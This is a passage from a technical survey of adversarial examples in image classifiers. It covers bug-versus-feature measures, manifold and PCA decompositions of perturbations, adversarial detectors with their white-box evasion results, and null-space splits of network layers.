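where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. The average in the denominator runs over pairs of benign images, x₁ with the label of x and x₂ with the wrong label that the attacked network gives x′. A score near 1 means that the other networks see x and x′ as different as, say, a cat and a deer. A score near 0 means that they hardly notice the change, which marks x′ as a bug.

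Crawford and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 networks and scored the attacks that succeeded. With 0.10 as the cut-off for a bug, they found:

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarially trained: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
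| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly change features. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. At 1/255, 23.1% of successful attacks score below 0.01 and 64.3% score below 0.10, so there is no sharp line between the two kinds. Crawford and colleagues also expect a continuum.

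They conclude that adversarial training both protects against bugs and makes features more robust. The figures support this for small budgets. At 5/255, bugs account for errors on roughly 14% of all images for the ordinary network and 9% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the comparison reverses, to about 0.2% for the ordinary network and 14% for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network still has bugs at 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack found them for nearly every image at that budget, but PGD follows the gradient to features once they are within reach. Comparing how many bugs two networks have would require an attack that looks for bugs directly.

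The measure also assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn the same features. If the attacked network has learned a predictive feature that the other four missed, an attack on that feature counts as a bug.

### What removes the bugs

Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from the network's training to finished adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. These changes therefore act as a form of purification that restores the right answer for most bugs but very few feature-based attacks. Unlike JS_Δ, this purification needs neither the benign original nor extra networks. However, the attacker in this test did not prepare for the random changes, and a white-box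 attacker could look for perturbations that survive them.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that keeps the loss low under small changes to the network's weights, also reduces bugs. At a budget of 1/255, SAM cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. It left the features as brittle as before. The average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate them was 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. At 3/255, accuracy with SAM was only 7.5%, because removing bugs helps little once the attacker can manipulate the non-robust features.

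Bugs do not appear to be the main reason networks trained on rebuilt images are less robust than adversarially trained ones. In Crawford and colleagues' repetition of that experiment, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0% for the network trained on rebuilt images and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.10, so most of them used features. When the researchers rebuilt the images again using this network's features, the results looked like the random starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none.

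### Brittle parts of robust features

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), helps to explain how non-robust features could return. It distinguishes two possible sources. Some non-robust features may respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object. Others may respond to small pieces of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is easy to alter although the dog as a whole is not. The paper calls these features entangled with robust ones.

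One test for entanglement used networks trained on relabelled images, so that only non-robust features were useful in training. These networks were then tested on images rebuilt from a robust network's features, where they should do no better than chance if the two kinds of feature were separate. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random wrong labels classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt images correctly, depending on how robust the source network was, and those trained with fixed targets classified 11% to 14% correctly. On nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%, the figures were 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with fixed targets.

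The fixed-target results are more informative, because reliance on robust features would push accuracy below chance. They are convincing on ImageNet but weak on CIFAR-10, where training worked less well. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 21.9% of the original test images correctly, about half the accuracy Ilyas and colleagues reported.

These results are consistent with the failure of the rebuilt images. Any pattern that links a rebuilt image to its label is there because it affected the robust network's features. If a dog's nose affects a robust "dog" feature, the rebuilt image contains a nose, and an ordinary network can learn the nose's texture instead of the dog's shape. On this account, the entanglement is in the images themselves, whereas a rival explanation, superposition, holds that the overlap is in how a network stores its features.

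Springer and colleagues also found that an ordinary network recognised 79.9% of images rebuilt from a very slightly robust network but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from another ordinary network. Two ordinary networks therefore share only some of their features. This weakens the assumption behind JS_Δ, since some of what it counts as bugs may be features that only one network learned.

Robust and non-robust features are entangled, which limits how cleanly anyone can split a perturbation. An attack on the texture of a dog's nose also slightly weakens the robust "dog" feature, so the same pixels belong to both components.

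### Splitting the features inside a network

*Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2022) divides a network's internal features for one image at a time, whereas the divisions so far have applied to datasets and whole adversarial examples. An information bottleneck limits the information a representation carries about the input while keeping the information it carries about the label. The paper imposes this limit with noise.

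Let Z be the output of the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of many channels, each responding to one kind of pattern. The method adds random noise of standard deviation σ_k to channel k and adjusts all the σ_k to minimise

classification loss + β · ½ Σ_k [σ_zk²/σ_k² + log(σ_k²/σ_zk²) − 1]

The classification loss measures how badly the rest of the network predicts the true label from the noisy channels. The sum pulls the noise in each channel towards that channel's natural variation, σ_zk, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If σ_k² is above the largest natural variance of any channel, the method classifies channel k as robust, because the prediction tolerates a lot of noise there. Otherwise, the channel is non-robust. Setting the non-robust channels to zero gives Z_r, and setting the robust channels to zero gives Z_nr. Z_r and Z_nr add up to Z.

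Kim and colleagues fitted this division on each benign image and then applied it to the attacked version. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Input | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| PGD attack | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |

The procedure that reaches 99.38% accuracy under attack chooses its channels using the true label and the benign image. A deployed system has neither, so it could not use this procedure as a defence. The first row shows that the selected channels also classify benign images correctly far more often than the whole network does, so the selection corrects mistakes that no attack caused. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it raises benign accuracy from 33.98% to 83.11%.

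The sum in the objective is smallest when each channel's noise equals its natural variation. At the objective's minimum, a channel's noise can exceed that level only if more noise lowers the classification loss. This suggests that the channels counted as robust are those in which noise favours the true label, which is a different property from tolerating noise or resisting an attack.

If the attack changes Z to Z̄, the same selection divides the perturbation's effect inside the network, Z̄ − Z, into two parts that add up exactly to the whole. The accuracies above do not test these parts on their own, because deleting a group of channels removes their benign content along with the attack's changes.

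Kim and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate each group of channels. For attacked inputs, the images from the non-robust channels tended to resemble the wrong class the network had predicted. This fits with entanglement, since features unrelated to anything people recognise should not produce recognisable images.

### Medical images

The division also applies to medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of small images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT slices. Networks trained on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five, reaching 59.24% on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). These accuracies are averaged over classes so that a common class cannot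 inflate them. Mouton and colleagues did not run a fixed-target version to rule out leaks from robust features, though 59.24% is far above the 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got from random labels with a robust network's perturbations.

Giving up non-robust features reduces accuracy on ordinary test images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. But when Mouton and colleagues altered the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions, the adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one, scoring 45.78% against 24.89% on the tissue slides and 60.90% against 27.72% on the retinal scans. Only the pneumonia X-rays did not follow this pattern.

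Non-robust features were thus brittle even under corruptions that were not chosen to fool a network, which is more than the definition requires. However, the corruptions were artificial, and the ordinary networks were not trained on them. Such training might have narrowed the gap. Images from a different hospital would be a better test of what happens in practice.

### When non-robust features mislead without an attack

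A feature can be useful on average and still indicate the wrong class for a particular image. If it takes only the values +1 and −1 and has a usefulness of 0.8, it is wrong on 10% of benign inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet by comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Both networks were right on 66.14% of the images and both were wrong on 19.57%. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.00%, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.28%, or 2,140 images. Zhang and colleagues call these images "jammed" and argue that non-robust features cause the ordinary network to misclassify them.

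After a filter removed fine detail from the jammed images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. It had previously been wrong on all of them, because the images were selected that way. When the fine detail of jammed images was transplanted onto other images that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network gave the new image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Jammed images reassembled from their own parts kept their wrong label 99.9% of the time. The misleading signal therefore depends on how fine detail lines up with the rest of the picture, which counts against treating a non-robust feature as a fixed pattern that could be cut from one image and pasted into another.

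The explanation in terms of misleading features is less certain than the measurements. Accuracy on a set chosen for its errors can only go up, so almost any change to the images will seem to help. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set, but 873 others entered it. Which images are jammed also depends heavily on the architecture. The jammed sets for different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined images. All of this would also happen if many of the images were so close to the decision boundary that any small change could make the prediction right or wrong. Two ordinary networks also disagree on some images, and measuring how often they do would show how much of the 4.28% is related to robustness.

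Zhang and colleagues' figures also show that filtering out non-robust features reduces accuracy. The filter restored 31.8% of the jammed images, a gain of about 1.4 percentage points over the whole collection. But it made the ordinary network misclassify 14.9% of the images that both networks had classified correctly, a loss of almost 10 points.

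## Directions in which benign data vary and directions in which they do not

Another way to split a perturbation δ uses a collection of benign inputs. It finds the directions in which those inputs differ from one another and separates the part of δ along those directions from the rest. Unlike the definitions of robust and non-robust features, this method needs no labels or attacker.

Natural images fill very little of the space of possible images. Setting every pixel at random produces something like television static and practically never a photograph. Researchers therefore often picture natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface turns one natural-looking image into another, such as a 7 into a slightly more slanted 7, while moving off it leads to images unlike any in the dataset.

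### Principal components

The simplest way to find these directions is principal component analysis (PCA). Given N benign inputs x_i with mean μ, we compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ

The variance of the data along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. Maximising this while keeping the length at 1 gives Cv = λv, so v must be an eigenvector of C, and the variance along it is λ. The first principal component u₁ is the eigenvector with the largest λ. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. This gives n perpendicular directions with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_n.

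Any perturbation is a sum of movements along these directions, so after choosing a cut-off k we can split it:

δ_on = Σ_{j≤k} (u_j·δ) u_j  and  δ_off = Σ_{j>k} (u_j·δ) u_j

Dividing each coefficient by √λ_j, a step called whitening, expresses the movement in standard deviations of the benign data. Suppose benign inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along u₁ and 0.01 along u₂, and an attacker shifts an input by 0.1 along both. The shift is 0.1 standard deviations along u₁ and 10 along u₂.

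A detector can use this difference in place of the clean original. Benign inputs almost never lie more than 0.03 from the mean along u₂, so an input about 0.1 away is suspicious whatever x was. Along u₁, the detector cannot tell a shift of 0.1 from the ordinary differences between benign inputs.

### A detector built on unusual components

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) presents a detector that tests for unusual weight on the components with the least variance. Hendrycks and Gimpel whitened each image and kept only the last coefficients, starting at the 700th of 784 on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. They used the variance of these coefficients within each image as its suspicion score.

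The AUC was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet against the fast gradient sign method. It was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4%, respectively, against an attack that takes many small steps.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by requiring the attack to keep each image's score within one standard deviation of the average for benign images. The attack found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10.

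That requirement is stricter than evasion requires. If benign scores followed a bell curve, about a third of benign images would fall outside the permitted band, whereas an attacker only has to stay below the alarm threshold. The MNIST result also depends heavily on the dataset. Every fast-gradient-sign digit scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the benign average. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so the last components have practically no variance, and whitening divides by nearly zero. Any change to those pixels therefore looks enormous after whitening, whether or not it affects the classifier.

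Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that future attacks might completely bypass each of their detectors. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated and bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, take this as a sign that such detectors depend on heuristic assumptions. The 2016 figures are therefore best read as grey-box results.

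### Projecting attacks onto the manifold

PCA finds one set of directions for the whole collection, but on a curved surface the directions change from image to image. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel estimated them separately at each image in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They used an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into k numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. They changed each number slightly and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. These k changes in the image span a flat approximation of the manifold near that image. Projecting δ onto it gives δ_on, and the remainder is δ_off.

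In one example, a PGD attack made a network classify an 8 as a 2. The off-manifold part of the perturbation was large and hard to interpret. The on-manifold part was small, but when amplified for display, it darkened the white segments that close the two loops of the 8, opening them as in a 2. In other examples, the on-manifold part closed the ring of a 6 to make a 0, and coloured the grass under a plane blue when the target class was "ship".

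These pictures should be interpreted with caution. An autoencoder trained on digits mostly produces digit-like changes, so even random noise might look like pen strokes after projection. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, so what it learned about natural changes can't have come from ships. Projecting random noise in the same way would show how much of the resemblance comes from the attack.

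Shamir and colleagues also measured the two parts. The effect in the table is the change in the gap between the network's scores for the target and original classes. The shares of squared length are calculated from their average length ratios.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
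| On-manifold share of a random direction | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| On-manifold share of a PGD perturbation | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| On-manifold share of the effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an attack confined to the manifold (unconstrained attack = 1) | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Length of an attack confined to off-manifold directions | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Almost all of the perturbation's effect comes from its off-manifold part. In the examples shown from the component test, adding δ_off alone to the image nearly changed the network's answer, while adding δ_on alone barely changed the scores. It is expected that δ_off alone falls just short, because the attack stopped as soon as the answer changed, so even the full perturbation was barely large enough.

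However, a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the manifold, because most dimensions lie off it. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the attack's perturbations lay less along the manifold than a random direction does. On MNIST, the share of their squared length along the manifold was over three times that of a random direction. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because a linear classifier can do well on MNIST.

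The linear approximation from the start of this report explains most of the table. If δ runs along the gradient g, the effect of δ_on is g·δ_on, which is proportional to the squared length of δ_on. A part with 3% of the squared length should therefore have 3% of the effect. By the same reasoning, attacks confined to the manifold should need to be about 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long as unconstrained ones, close to the measured 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70. So the on-manifold part has little effect mainly because there are few on-manifold directions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the network was more sensitive to the average on-manifold direction than to the average off-manifold one.

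The estimated manifold also approximates natural images only roughly. On CIFAR-10, images were on average 7.88 from their reconstructions, while a successful attack moved an image by only about 0.3. A detector that measured distance from the manifold could hardly detect the attack.

### Why a network would be sensitive off the manifold

Shamir and colleagues attribute the pattern to how they think training shapes the decision boundary. The benign images can be pictured as a flat sheet in a room. In their account, training first moves the boundary close to the sheet, then bends it into shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The network can keep the dimples shallow if its confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet. An attacker then needs only a short step up or down to cross the boundary.

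A linear score shows why this steepness is compatible with benign data. Suppose the score is x₁ + 50x₂, and benign inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in x₁ and 0.01 in x₂. The second term then has a standard deviation of 0.5 on benign data, half that of the first. But shifting x₁ by −0.1 lowers the score by only 0.1, while the same shift in x₂ lowers it by 5. If x₂ did not vary in the benign data, its weight could be any size without affecting benign accuracy.

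Shamir and colleagues use the same picture to explain how a network can learn from images with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this result to non-robust features. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamole up by 2ε, and the experimenters swap the labels. A new network trained on the moved images can fit the new labels with a boundary in nearly the same place as the old one, which would also classify the unmoved images correctly.

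This works only if the new boundary passes between the moved images and their original positions. A boundary further away would fit the training labels equally well but misclassify the unmoved images. Shamir and colleagues argue that boundaries stay close to the training images. They consider their account compatible with the one based on features, and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features and on-manifold directions with robust ones.

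### Adding up the two kinds of risk

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* that resisting every perturbation along the manifold and nearly every perturbation perpendicular to it does not guarantee that a classifier resists nearly all perturbations.

At a point x on a smooth manifold, tangential directions run along the surface and normal directions are perpendicular to it. Zhang and colleagues define four risks, each the probability that a random benign input has a certain weakness:

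- R_std is the standard risk that the classifier gets the input wrong without any perturbation.
- R_adv(ε) is the adversarial risk that it gets some point within distance ε wrong.
- R_in(2ε) is the in-manifold risk that it gets some point wrong that is on the manifold and within 2ε.
- R_nor(ε) is the normal risk that a movement of at most ε in a normal direction makes it wrong.

For a two-class problem, and for ε below a limit set by the shape of the manifold, they prove that

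R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + NNR(ε)

The extra term, the nearby normal risk, covers inputs that have no harmful normal movement and no harmful in-manifold movement within 2ε, but lie within 2ε of another point on the manifold that does have a harmful normal movement.

The proof considers an adversarial input x′ within ε of a point x on the manifold. If x′ equals x, the error counts toward the standard risk. If x′ lies in a normal direction from x, the error counts toward the normal risk. Otherwise, let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Since x″ is at least as close to x′ as x is, it is within ε of x′ and therefore within 2ε of x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, the error counts toward the in-manifold risk. If it gets x″ right, then x′ is a harmful normal perturbation of x″, which the extra term covers.

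An example shows why the bound needs this term. Suppose the manifold is a line segment from 0 to 1 in a plane, with the same correct label everywhere. The classifier is right on the segment and up to a height of 1 above it, except over 100 narrow slots where the boundary dips to 0.05. Together, the slots cover 1% of the segment. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 who can only move up succeeds from 1% of the points, and one who can only move along the segment never succeeds. But every point is within 0.01 of a slot, so an attacker who can move sideways and then up succeeds from all of them.

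For most points in this example, as in the earlier split by coordinate, the two components change the answer only when combined. A defence could therefore pass separate tests against each kind of perturbation and still fail against mixtures of the two.

If the normal risk is exactly zero, the extra term disappears, and the adversarial risk is at most R_std + R_in(2ε). Zhang and colleagues suggest training against normal perturbations for this reason. They tested the bound only on artificial data in two and three dimensions, where they knew the manifold exactly. For points on a circle with ε = 0.1, an ordinary network's adversarial risk was 7.1%, and the bound was 16.5%.

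### Which components attacks use

On real images, one can at least measure how much of an attack lies along each principal component. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) does this for three networks from each of four sets of models, trained on CIFAR-10 (with and without augmented images) and two similar collections of small photographs. For 10,000 images per network, Mouton searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary and split the change needed to reach it into principal components.

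The top components, which together explain 70% of the variance in the benign images, received less than about 1% of the perturbation. The lowest components, which explain the last 1% of the variance, received between 40% and 80%. The middle components, which explain the remaining 29%, received the most per component.

A few components explain most of the variance in natural images, so even random noise would put only a small share into the top group. The peak in the middle is more informative because it shows that attackers don't just move wherever benign images vary least, which would put the most into the lowest components individually. The networks seem most vulnerable in directions where benign images vary a little, perhaps because such directions still carry information about the class.

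Mouton's shares are based on sums of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours large groups of small coefficients. For example, if a perturbation has one coefficient of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the large coefficient accounts for half the squared length but only 9% of the sum. The lowest components' share of the squared length may therefore be well below Mouton's 40% to 80%.

These results also suggest a weakness in detectors that use only the lowest components. Much of the perturbation there may have little effect on the classifier, while the middle components each affect it more and look less unusual.

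### Unusual does not mean irrelevant

The component test by Shamir and colleagues shows that the off-manifold part of a perturbation is often the part that matters to the model's decision. If that part is irrelevant to the oracle's decision, a defence can discard it without losing the correct answer. This is often the case for small attacks, since people ignore faint noise that no natural image contains. But how much benign data vary in a direction does not determine whether that direction affects the correct label.

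Mouton gives an example in which the direction that varies least determines the label. Positive inputs have a first coordinate of 1, negative inputs have −1, and all other coordinates are noise with a standard deviation of 10. PCA ranks the first coordinate last because it varies least. A split that keeps only the top components would therefore place the coordinate that determines the label off the manifold and the noise on it. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, PCA would rank the first coordinate first, although the rule for the label would be the same.

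Lighting and background vary a great deal between benign photographs of cats, but changing them doesn't affect whether the photograph shows a cat. Such changes are on the manifold but irrelevant to the correct decision. A change can also be off the manifold and relevant. If someone covers the left side of an 8 with a fine checkerboard pattern, the result looks like no handwritten digit in the collection, but a person may well read it as a 3.

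An on-manifold change can also alter the correct label without leaving anything unusual to detect. When Shamir and colleagues confined their attack to the manifold on CIFAR-10, it shortened a plane's wings and recoloured the plane to resemble a bird. If such a change went far enough, the image would be a natural picture of another class, and purification that moves inputs back towards the benign distribution could not recover the original label.

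### FeatureLens and the return of image statistics

Recent detectors still compare inputs with benign data but use other measurements. FeatureLens reduces each image to 51 numbers, without using the internals of the classifier it protects. Nine describe how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail, and 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes. Two more describe edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image lies from a benign reference set. A small second classifier then uses these numbers to label the image benign or adversarial. Unlike the PCA detector, which needs only benign images to define its components, this second classifier also needs adversarial examples for training.

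When trained and tested on the same type of attack, the version based on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was 99.5% to 99.85% accurate on balanced sets. When the two attacks differed, its accuracy averaged about 95%. The lowest accuracy for any version was 86.17%, for a small neural network trained on an attack by Carlini and Wagner and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. The network's AUC in that test was still 99.19%, so it ranked the images almost perfectly, but its threshold was wrong. Anyone deploying it against an unfamiliar attack would face the same problem.

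Yang and colleagues describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing, yet they report results for detectors trained on it, which makes that part of the comparison hard to interpret. They also offer a proof that a linear classifier can separate benign from adversarial images, but the proof only separates one image from its own attacked copy. This is possible for any two different points, and it doesn't show that one classifier can separate all such pairs.

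Detection was harder when the perturbation was smaller. On images designed to make a vision-language model follow harmful instructions, detection accuracy fell from 98.20% with no limit on the perturbation to 86.82% with a limit of 16/255. None of the attacks in the main experiments targeted the detector, so the results don't show how well it works against white-box attackers. Since the 51 statistics come from known formulas, such an attacker could check every candidate image against them.

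### Inconsistency between layers

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares how attacks and benign changes affect a network's internal activations. It measures how much the difference in activations between an original image and its altered copy grows from one layer to the next. Random crops, flips and noise exceeded the usual growth at some layer in 3.57% of cases, while attacks did so in 87.51%. On average, the largest jump between layers accounted for 70% of an attack's total growth.

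These measurements need the clean original, which the detector does not have, so it uses two substitute scores. For the first, small networks trained only on benign images reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer before the output. Large errors concentrated in a few layers raise suspicion. For the second, the detector slightly transforms the input and checks whether the output changes too much relative to the internal activations. It then expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the normal value for benign images and adds the squares. As with whitening, deviations are judged relative to benign variation.

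In grey-box tests on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.85% against the fast gradient sign method and 95.95% against an attack that only queries the classifier. However, the comparison depends on which inputs count as benign. When Yun and colleagues strongly changed the distribution of benign images, the old threshold flagged too many of them. Resetting the threshold on examples from the changed distribution brought the false alarm rate back to 4.50–5.36%, close to the intended 5%.

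They also tested white-box attacks, counting one as successful only if it fooled the classifier and escaped detection. With a budget of 8/255 and a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the system withstood the attack on only 20.72% to 23.39% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Raising the false-alarm rate to 25% increased this to between 44.48% and 54.32%, compared with about 19% for two earlier detectors.

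The two goals conflicted. In 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD examples, the direction that best fooled the classifier pointed partly against the direction that best reduced the reconstruction score. This conflict makes evasion harder, but not hard enough for the detector to work alone. With an adversarially trained classifier, the system withstood 93.32% to 93.57% of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. How much the detector contributes to that figure depends on how many of the attacks the classifier would have resisted without it.

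## Changes that a network layer cannot register

Splits based on benign data depend on which inputs someone collected. A network's weights allow an exact split that needs no data. Many layers compute fewer numbers than they receive, so some changes to their input leave their output unchanged. The later layers work only from that output, so these changes cannot affect the network's answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call such changes harmless and use them to divide any perturbation in two.

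### Dividing a perturbation with a matrix

A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows to give m outputs. (Most layers also add a constant to each output, but it cancels when we compare two outputs.) Adding δ to the input changes the output by A(x + δ) − Ax = Aδ, so δ has no effect on the output exactly when Aδ = 0. The vectors that satisfy this equation form the null space of A. Adding one of them does not change the output for any input, because Aδ does not depend on x. The same is true at any size, because every multiple of a vector in the null space is also in it.

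The null space has dimension n − rank(A), where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The rank cannot exceed m, so a layer with more inputs than outputs has at least n − m dimensions along which the input can change without changing the layer's output.

We split δ by projecting it onto the null space. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, the harmless part is UUᵀδ and the effective part is δ − UUᵀδ.

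For example, let A have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It has three inputs, two outputs and rank 2, so there is one harmless direction. This is (1, 1, −1), which gives 1 − 1 = 0 in both rows. An attacker adds δ = (0.3, 0, 0):

| | Vector | Length | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.300 | (0.3, 0) |
| Harmless part | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.173 | (0, 0) |
| Effective part | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.245 | (0.3, 0) |

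The attacker changed only the first number, but both parts involve all three. A third of the squared length is harmless.

The split is unique only because the two parts must be perpendicular. Without that rule, we could take (1, 1, −1) as the harmless part and (−0.7, −1, 1) as the rest, which also changes the output by (0.3, 0). Chen and colleagues prove that two perturbations change the layer's output in the same way exactly when they have the same effective part, and that the effective part is the shortest perturbation that produces that change. Every successful attack therefore belongs to an infinite family of equally successful attacks, some of which are very large.

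If A is the first layer of a deep network, the split passes the component test by construction. The network produces the same output for x plus the effective part as for x + δ, and the same output for x plus the harmless part as for x.

### How ReLU adds harmless changes

Most networks apply a ReLU between linear layers. It replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so a change that only turns negative numbers into other negative numbers also has no effect on the output. Which changes these are depends on the input.

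With the same A, the input x = (0.5, −0.9, 0.2) gives the layer output (0.7, −0.7), which the ReLU turns into (0.7, 0). Adding (0, 0.3, 0) to x raises the second output to −0.4, which the ReLU still turns into 0. The change therefore has no effect after the ReLU for this input, although it is not in the null space of A. Adding three times as much raises the second output to 0.2, which changes the ReLU's output. For the input (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), the second output starts at 0.3, so even the smaller change affects the ReLU's output.

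Chen and colleagues answer the same question for other common steps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window, so changes to the others have no effect as long as they do not exceed it. Softmax turns the final scores into probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every score. Functions that give every input a different output, such as the sigmoid, add no harmless changes.

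So the effective part is only an upper limit on what matters to the model. In the ReLU example, (0, 0.3, 0) has the effective part (−0.1, 0.2, 0.1), but neither changes the ReLU's output for the first input. A change outside the null space may leave the label, or even the network's whole output, as it was, although Chen and colleagues call all such changes "harmful".

### Output errors on CIFAR-10

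To test the split, Chen and colleagues ran PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 images. They kept only the null-space part of each perturbation, rescaled it to a largest entry of 8/255 and then multiplied it by up to 256. The table gives the root mean squared difference between a ResNet-50's outputs for changed and unchanged images:

| | Base size | 8 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 6.1994 | 5.6122 | 11.2747 |
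| Gaussian noise | 0.1226 | 1.7871 | 5.0009 |
| Least harmful direction | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.0105 |
| Harmless perturbation | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The errors in the last row are about the size expected from computer rounding. At 32 times the base size, the largest change to a pixel is as big as the whole range from black to white. Clipping pixel values to the valid range would therefore spoil the cancellation, so "harmless at any size" holds only for inputs without such limits.

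If a layer has no null space, the least harmful direction can serve as a substitute for it. This is the unit vector δ that makes Aδ shortest, which is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue. The calculation is the same as for the last principal component, with AᵀA in place of the covariance matrix of the data.

The null space in this test had 512 of 3,072 dimensions, so on average five sixths of the Gaussian noise's squared length was in the effective part. Yet at the base size, the noise changed the output about 50 times less than the attack did. Most of the difference between an attack and ordinary noise therefore lies within the effective part, which the exact split does not divide further.

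### Which networks have a null space

Chen and colleagues had to alter the ResNet-50 to give it those 512 dimensions. Its usual first layer slides 64 small patterns of weights, called kernels, across the image two pixels at a time and turns 3,072 pixel values into 16,384 outputs. A layer with more outputs than inputs normally has no null space, so they added a layer in front with only 10 kernels. At the same step size, this layer has 2,560 outputs, which leaves a null space of 3,072 − 2,560 = 512 dimensions. If the kernels move one pixel at a time, 64 of them give 65,536 outputs, and three are enough to eliminate the null space.

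Later layers more often reduce the number of dimensions. One layer inside the ResNet-50 takes 16,384 numbers and has 12,288 harmless dimensions. But to use this layer, Chen and colleagues removed its skip connection, which carries the layer's input past it to later layers. A harmless change to internal activations is also relevant to δ only if some change to the image produces it.

Some standard networks do have a null space at the first layer. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, examined ready-made vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same matrix:

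| Model | Patch size | Inputs per patch | Outputs per patch | Harmless dimensions per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 |

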